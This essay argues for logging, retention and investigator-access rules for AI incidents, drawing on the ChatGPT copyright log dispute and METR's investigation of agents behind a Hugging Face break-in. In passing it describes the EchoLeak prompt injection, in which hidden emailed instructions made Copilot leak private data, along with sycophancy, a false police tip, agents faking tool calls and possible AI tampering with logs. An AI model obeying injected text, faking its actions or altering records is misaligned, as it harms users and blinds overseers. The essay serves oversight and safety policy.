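The federal guidance of October 2026 leaves AI developers to decide which records to create and how long to keep them. A law would have to specify both. It would also face the same five objections as earlier recorder mandates. The earlier answers help with all five, but none fits perfectly, mainly because AI logs consist largely of what customers typed in private.

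### What investigators need

An AI agent's mistake can begin in the model's training, in the instructions it received or in a web page it opened along the way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out the information an investigator would need to tell these causes apart:

- **Activity logs** cover everything that went into and came out of the agent. They include the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its answers and actions.
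- **System documentation** covers the model version, how the developer trained it and what changed in each update.
- **Tool information** covers what the agent could reach, such as a browser or a payment account, and what happened when it did.

The EchoLeak flaw shows how little the public usually learns without such records. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the published accounts don't establish why the model complied. It may have treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have marked the text as suspect in its reasoning and complied anyway. These faults probably need different repairs, and investigators would need the logs and reasoning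 to tell which occurred.

Conversation logs would not explain every failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. An investigator could read thousands of flattering chats without discovering this, so Ezell and colleagues also want developers to log what they change in each version.

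Under the proposal, an incident report would contain much less than the developer's own archive. It would include the model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete records and show them to investigators on request. This seems sensible, because most incidents will not need a full investigation.

Unlike aviation investigators, who cannot fly a crashed aircraft again, AI investigators can often rerun the system if the developer has kept the same model version and settings. But they can't take a model's written reasoning at face value, since it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

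### Why customers' words are harder to protect

A flight recorder holds machine readings and the speech of a few employees who know it is there. A chatbot's log may hold questions about illnesses, debts and marriages from people outside the company. An agent's log can also include emails from people who have never used the service. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that overseeing a model's training does not.

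The techniques that protected truck drivers and investors work poorly on chat text. An electronic log can round off a truck's location, and the stock market's audit trail can replace a name with a code, because each detail has its own field. In a chat, identifying details are scattered through the sentences. Someone who mentions a rare disease, an unusual job and a small town may be recognisable even after software has removed every name.

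### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

In 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, alleging that training models on its articles infringed its copyright. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to measure how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

On May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled them to erase. The judge thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, and a few days later she refused to reconsider the order.

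OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the publishers' request "sweeping and unnecessary" and said that it conflicted with the company's commitments to users. The order covered consumer accounts and many businesses that connected their software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover large corporate and educational subscriptions, or customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI never stores prompts or answers. Ordinary consumers therefore had less protection than customers on more expensive terms.

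OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team access them. In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new chats as of September 26, except for logs from listed accounts. OpenAI still had to hold most of the chats it had already set aside, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The blanket order, which lasted about four and a half months, showed that litigation can override a company's deletion policy, so a law that sets a retention period would also need to say when a court may extend it.

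The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about how many logs the publishers could read. The publishers asked for 120 million in July 2025, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI drew these at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out its business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

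In October OpenAI proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99 per cent of the transcripts were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. If so, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant to the case.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample anyway. She reasoned that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the parties could use it.

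OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the orders in January 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He also held that she did not have to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein thought it barely applied because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to the company.

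Rejecting OpenAI's search was reasonable, since the publishers could not have checked what it had missed. The point about voluntary disclosure is less convincing, because users chose to share their words with OpenAI, not with a newspaper's lawyers. OpenAI was also arguing for their privacy while defending itself.

The safeguards have since come under strain. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which brought the total close to the publishers' original request. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

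The publishers also allege that OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use before the lawsuit. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the 20 million chats allegedly arrived so heavily redacted that they were "unusable". If the allegations are true, OpenAI overstated how hard it would be to provide the logs. The heavy redaction would also show how hard it is to de-identify conversations, because removing everything that might identify someone can destroy the evidence.

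Outsiders can also come to read chats without going through the courts. In September 2026, two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action alleging that staff at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The copyright case was still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

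### What storage would cost

Storage costs are one reason many AI companies keep logs only briefly, according to Ezell and colleagues. A worked example using only assumed figures suggests that text, at least, costs little to store.

Suppose a service handles one million sessions a day, each 50,000 tokens long. A token is a short piece of text, and at four bytes each a session takes up 200 kB. The service then produces 200 GB a day, or 36 TB over 180 days. It also writes a 2 kB summary of each session, known as metadata, which adds up to 360 GB over the same period. Finally, one session in 100,000 triggers a rule that preserves it in full, which means ten sessions a day. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the options compare as follows:

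| What the service keeps | Sessions in storage | Volume | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text for 180 days | 180 million | 36 TB | $720 |
| Full text for 30 days | 30 million | 6 TB | $120 |
| Metadata for 180 days | 180 million | 360 GB | About $7 |
| Only the preserved sessions, after 180 days | 1,800 | 360 MB | Less than one cent |

Even the most expensive option costs less than $9,000 a year. A service a thousand times larger would pay about $8.6 million a year, which a company with that many users could probably afford. Backups and security would cost extra. The logs of agents that use a browser may consist of screenshots, which would add much more. If each session included 100 screenshots of 200 kB, the 180-day archive would grow about a hundredfold and cost some $73,000 a month.

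Reading the logs would cost far more than storing them. A 50,000-token session is roughly 37,500 English words, which take two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading the ten sessions preserved each day would take 25 hours, the work of at least three full-time staff. The service a thousand times larger would need more than 3,000 readers. Developers would therefore have to rely on software to pick out the sessions worth reading, and it would miss some.

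Longer deadlines made the cost of flight recorders easier to bear. Giving AI developers more time to comply would help them build the logging system, but it would not reduce the time needed to read the logs.

### What to keep and for how long

Storage is cheap, so the best reason to delete logs is privacy. Keeping full text for 180 days would leave 180 million private sessions exposed to thieves, curious employees and litigants. Keeping it for 30 days would reduce that number to 30 million.

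Thirty days also fits existing practice. In 2025 OpenAI removed business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and Anthropic generally stored its own business customers' for the same period. A 30-day minimum would let OpenAI keep its promise about deleted chats, but a 180-day minimum would force it to break that promise to every user, much as the court order did.

Developers may discover an incident only after a rolling log has deleted the record of it. A car's crash recorder saves its rolling buffer when it detects a sudden change in speed, but a harmful chat produces no comparable signal to trigger saving. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, a 30-day log would have been deleted before the company noticed the incident.

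But that model was being tested, so its log presumably held little or no customer text. Developers can keep records of their own tests much longer without the same privacy problem, and many of the breakouts of 2026 happened in tests. The storage would also be affordable, since the text from 50,000 test agents producing ten million tokens each would fill only 2 TB.

For customers' sessions, the developer could keep metadata longer than the words. A reasonable set of rules would be:

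| Record | What it contains | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every session | Time, model version, version of the standing instructions, safeguards in force, a code for the customer, tools used, and each outside action such as a payment or message | 180 days |
| Full customer sessions | Prompts, outside material, reasoning, outputs and tool results | 30 days |
| Preserved sessions | The full session and the settings needed to rerun it | Five years, but 90 days if reviewers find no incident |
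| The developer's own tests of agents | Everything | Two years |

The metadata would have shown that an agent submitted a form to the State Department's website, even after the rest of the log was gone. A 2 kB record has room for only about 20 actions of 100 bytes each, so an agent that works for days would need a larger one. Metadata can also reveal private matters, because a list of websites may include a clinic's or a lawyer's. The rules should therefore require the address of an outside website only when the agent changed something there. They should also leave out a user's precise location, although Ezell and colleagues would include location data.

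A rule requiring developers to save a session after certain events matters more than any retention period. Those events should include an alert from an automatic monitor, a complaint from an outsider, an unauthorised payment and an attempt to alter the log. User complaints should also count, because an AI company is likely to hear of a problem before a regulator does. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European poll in which 81 per cent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider and only 10 per cent told a government agency.

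Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs longer when agents can spend a user's money or handle weapons-related material. That is a good reason to extend the 30-day retention period for those sessions, as long as the customer knows.

Customers with zero data retention agreements are harder to accommodate. Ezell and colleagues would restrict who qualifies. Another option is to honour the agreement for the text but still require metadata, and to save a session's text only if something triggers preservation while the session is running. Investigators would then lack the text for any incident that came to light later. That is a real drawback, but law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms.

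### What OpenAI let METR see

Developers also fear that investigators will expose trade secrets. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in offers a useful test, because OpenAI showed outsiders some very sensitive records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

| What METR received | What METR did not receive |
|---|---|
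| Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning | The ability to query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| A copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files | A mandate to study earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
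| Conversations with nine researchers | The final say over what it could publish |
| About $400,000 of free computing to analyse the data | A mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs |

OpenAI chose the dates METR would investigate and could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited METR to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR wrote that OpenAI had made no redactions important to METR's conclusions other than those noted in the report. METR also praised the company's openness. Some of the limits had plausible reasons. For example, OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the deactivated model either.

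OpenAI's selection of transcripts also limited METR's findings. During the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board, and METR significantly revised its report. The publishers in the copyright case had objected when OpenAI offered to choose the relevant chats itself. Investigators should be able to choose their own sample, even when the company holding the data cooperates.

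METR did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. But before the investigation, it had argued that outsiders should check whether misconduct could be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

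METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It said this had influenced some judgement calls in editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An air accident investigator who takes custody of the flight recorder has less reason to worry about being invited back. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* posted to the forum LessWrong called for access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary for incidents above a certain severity.

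The terms suggest an answer to the trade secret objection. OpenAI evidently considered it acceptable for outsiders to read raw reasoning at its offices, and mainly wanted to control publication. A law could let accredited investigators read everything in a secure setting and let the developer mark passages as secret, similar to how NHTSA lets companies do so with crash narratives. This would work only if someone other than the developer rejected weak secrecy claims.

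An AI developer would often have a stronger confidentiality claim over reasoning traces than Tesla had over crash narratives, since a rival could train its own model on a large collection of traces. Occasional short extracts would be much less useful for training, so the developer should have to explain why publishing them would cause harm.

### Who should hold the records

Most records should stay with the developer. Copying 30 million private sessions into a government database would create the kind of breach risk that led the SEC to drop investors' names from its audit trail.

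Preserved sessions are few enough for a trusted third party to hold a second, encrypted copy. NASA was able to receive pilots' reports because it did not regulate pilots, and NIST could hold the copies for a similar reason, since it writes standards but does not enforce them. Congress would have to exempt the copies from the Freedom of Information Act. NIST should open a copy only for an investigation, so that it does not routinely read people's chats.

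The custodian could also help detect tampering. Each metadata record would contain a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full session, and the developer would send the custodian a single fingerprint of each day's records. If a session were later changed, the fingerprints would no longer match. This would not catch an agent that falsified the log as the developer's system wrote it. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied contained faked tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. METR's experiments were small, but they show that developers need to record tool calls somewhere that the agent cannot reach.

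### Reports, blame and negligence

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries to see which arrangements might suit AI. They classify schemes by seven features: purpose, who reports and to whom, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. They found that few schemes are used both to learn safety lessons and to punish wrongdoers, and they suggest that governments may need a separate scheme for each purpose.

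GovAI is more willing to impose requirements. Its policy brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. It also recommends making agents easier to trace to their developers, and requiring companies to plan repairs that regulators then check. In return, companies that report early and candidly would get legal protection under a pilot safe harbour.

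Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, which gives many more chances to learn. But most near-miss schemes are voluntary, and a compulsory one needs a clear threshold. Wei and Heim describe state laws that did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

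The argument for separating reports from liability rests partly on surveys. In one, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not use the reports. The doctors were predicting their own behaviour, so the actual effect might be smaller. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear lawsuits, which is a strong reason to pair any protection with a logging duty.

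The main objection to protecting reported data is that a developer could release a carelessly made product, report the damage promptly and so keep the most damaging evidence from its victims. Punishment can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the companies became more careful.

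The objection is more serious for AI than for aviation. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake is usually aboard the aircraft, so pilots still have a reason to be careful without the threat of a fine. An AI company's managers are seldom harmed when their product harms strangers. Also, under the law on cyberattack reports, people suing a company can still get its server logs, but in an AI case the session log may be the only evidence.

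The protection should therefore be narrower than the limits on cockpit recordings:

- Regulators could not penalise a developer solely because of what it reported, but could act on evidence from elsewhere. The developer would lose this protection if it hid the incident, caused it deliberately or failed to fix a fault it had already reported.
- Police would need a warrant to read a customer's session, and developers could not train models on records they kept only because of the duty.
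- Customers could always obtain their own sessions. Other litigants could obtain a preserved session only if a judge read it in private and found that a fair trial required it.

These limits would cover only the records the law required a developer to keep. Logs it kept for its own business would remain open to ordinary requests for evidence, so the publishers in the ChatGPT case could still have obtained their sample. To extend the retention period, a court would have to name particular accounts or incidents, as the revised order of October 2025 partly did.

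### Whether the government may demand the logs

A clear statute would settle most doubts about an agency's authority, but not the constitutional ones. The warrant exception for truck drivers' logs depended on decades of close regulation, which AI development lacks. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on hotels is a closer comparison because it concerned guest registers, which, like AI deployment data, are records about customers. The Court held that a hotel must have the chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for its register before it faces a penalty for refusing.

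An AI law could include the same right without much loss of speed, provided the developer had to preserve the records during the review. Routine incident reports would probably raise fewer difficulties because they need not contain customers' words.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Wei and Heim treat aviation's voluntary reporting system as the gold standard but doubt that it would suit AI. American railways copied it with a confidential system for reporting close calls, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. If the model did not work in a similar industry, even with NASA as a trusted recipient of the reports, AI developers may not volunteer either.

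Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI developers might hold back. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Airlines run some of their reporting programmes with unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. Close cooperation between companies and regulators, which helped aviation, could let AI companies capture their regulator. AI incidents also occur in many industries, so the people who know about them may be doctors, bank staff or schoolteachers who have never heard of the reporting scheme.

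Pilots' unions won many of the limits on the use of cockpit recordings, but chatbot users have no comparable body. Although OpenAI argued for users' privacy in court, its interests will not always match theirs, so legislators would have to write protections for users without an organization negotiating on their behalf.

An aircraft crash is also obvious, whereas bad medical advice from a chatbot may harm someone without anyone connecting the two. A log helps only once someone thinks to ask whether the advice caused the harm. People have disabled flight recorders, but investigators of AI incidents must also consider whether the AI itself has interfered with the record.

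METR had too many transcripts to read, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis but no specific lies, and it acknowledged that it could not rule out deception.

A logging duty would also miss some users, because people who download a model and run it on their own computers can switch the logging off. Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But Ansari assumed a cooperative company and users with limited skills.

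These are good reasons not to copy aviation's voluntary scheme for the whole AI industry, but they apply less to developers' own test environments. A few companies control the systems there, little customer text is involved, and engineers often see near misses first. A confidential channel for those engineers could work much as NASA's does for pilots, even if the companies reported only because the law required it.
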